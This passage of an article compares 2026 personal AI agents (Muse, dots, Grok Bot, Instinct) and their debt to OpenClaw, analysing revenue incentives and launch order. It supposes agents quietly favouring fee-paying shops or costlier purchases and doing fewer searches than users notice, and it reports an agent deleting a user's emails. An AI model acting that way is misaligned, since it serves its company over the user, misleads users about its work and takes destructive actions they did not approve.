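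A company that funds its agent with a 2 per cent share of sales would earn $12 from the new machine and at most $2 from the repair, or nothing if the repairer hadn't signed up. Charging every shop the same percentage would remove the incentive to favour one shop over another, but the company would still earn more when the user bought a more expensive machine. It would also lose revenue when the agent did some of its most useful work, such as cancelling an order or talking the user out of one. Siegler suggests in *The AI Assistant Wars* (2026) that saving people money is a good way to keep them using an agent. Meta also promises lower bills in its launch post, but a fee on sales wouldn't reward it for delivering them.

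Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. This helps protect privacy, but even without advertising data, Muse could favour a shop that pays the fee. Users could judge its advice better if Muse showed which businesses pay and how much.

A subscription is better in this respect, since OpenAI gets the same $20 whether the user repairs the machine or replaces it. But every extra search costs OpenAI money, so OpenAI gains if the dot compares three shops instead of 20 and the user doesn't notice. It also gains when a user runs out of allowance and moves to a bigger plan, which gives it some reason to let dots be wasteful. Which of these opposing incentives is stronger probably depends on how close the user is to the limit.

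OpenAI may soon rely on more than subscriptions. In January it announced plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and when it added checkout to ChatGPT in 2025, it told merchants they would pay a fee on completed purchases. Altman wants a version of dots for billions of people, most of whom won't pay $20 a month, and a free version would need the same kind of revenue as a free Muse.

Apple has little reason to care which washing machine someone buys, but more reason to care which agent arranges the purchase and whether the payment goes through Apple's own services. Any bias would therefore more likely show in what it lets other companies' agents do on an iPhone. Instinct is the hardest to judge because its users don't pay and the company hasn't shown who will, so users can't yet tell whose interests its advice might one day serve.

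### Where OpenAI led and where it followed

OpenAI had the components of a personal agent early. It released ChatGPT agent more than a year before Muse, and before OpenClaw existed, so Steinberger can't have contributed to that lead. After he joined, OpenAI was also the first to offer a hosted personal agent across most of the world.

OpenAI released its finished product, dots, after Grok Bot, Instinct and Muse had all come out. SpaceXAI was first to offer one person several standing agents. Meta was first with a free version for the general public and with an agent that people could message on WhatsApp, where Steinberger had started. It did this without Steinberger and, apparently, without the agent start-up Manus, which it tried to buy until, in Siegler's words, "China had other plans".

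OpenAI might have launched even later without Steinberger. It could also have been waiting for cheaper models, since Altman has said that dots need a lot of computing. The launch dates fit both explanations, but they do show that hiring OpenClaw's creator didn't guarantee that OpenAI would launch first.

### What the rivals owe to OpenClaw

Siegler calls OpenClaw the "wake up call" that led the large companies to pursue personal agents. Just before Muse appeared, when it was still known outside Meta as Project Hatch, he described it as "OpenClaw for Normies". The comparison is fair, since Muse offers much of what OpenClaw's early users wanted without the Mac mini. But this is an outsider's description, and Axios reported that Muse had been "long in development".

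Meta's own staff provide a firmer connection. Zuckerberg tried OpenClaw while he was recruiting Steinberger, and Summer Yue, whose agent started deleting her emails, works at Meta. Meta executives told Axios that Muse asks for approval selectively, to keep people from approving by reflex. They could have learned about the dangers of agents from any security specialist, but they also had a vivid example in Yue's experience.

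SpaceXAI's connection to OpenClaw is commercial. According to TokenFeed, xAI let Grok subscribers use its models inside OpenClaw at no extra cost, while Anthropic charged its own subscribers separately. Grok Bot then gave the same customers a reason to leave OpenClaw. InfoQ (2026) reported that one user wrote on X that Grok Bot had replaced both OpenClaw and a similar agent called Hermes, as well as the model on his own computer. That is one enthusiast's opinion, though Siegler also thought the early excitement about OpenClaw had died down by the autumn.

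The evidence for Instinct is weaker. Shinn founded the company in 2025, the year Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw, and the two products share little beyond the idea of texting an assistant. ClawBeat's *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026), a machine-written summary of an Axios article, describes Instinct, Muse, Grok Bot and Siri as competitors and mentions OpenAI's hiring of Steinberger, but it doesn't show that any of them copied OpenClaw.

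Outsiders may never find out whether Meta or SpaceXAI used OpenClaw's code. Its licence requires a copyright notice only in copies that a company distributes, so either company could have run parts of OpenClaw on its own servers without having to tell anyone.
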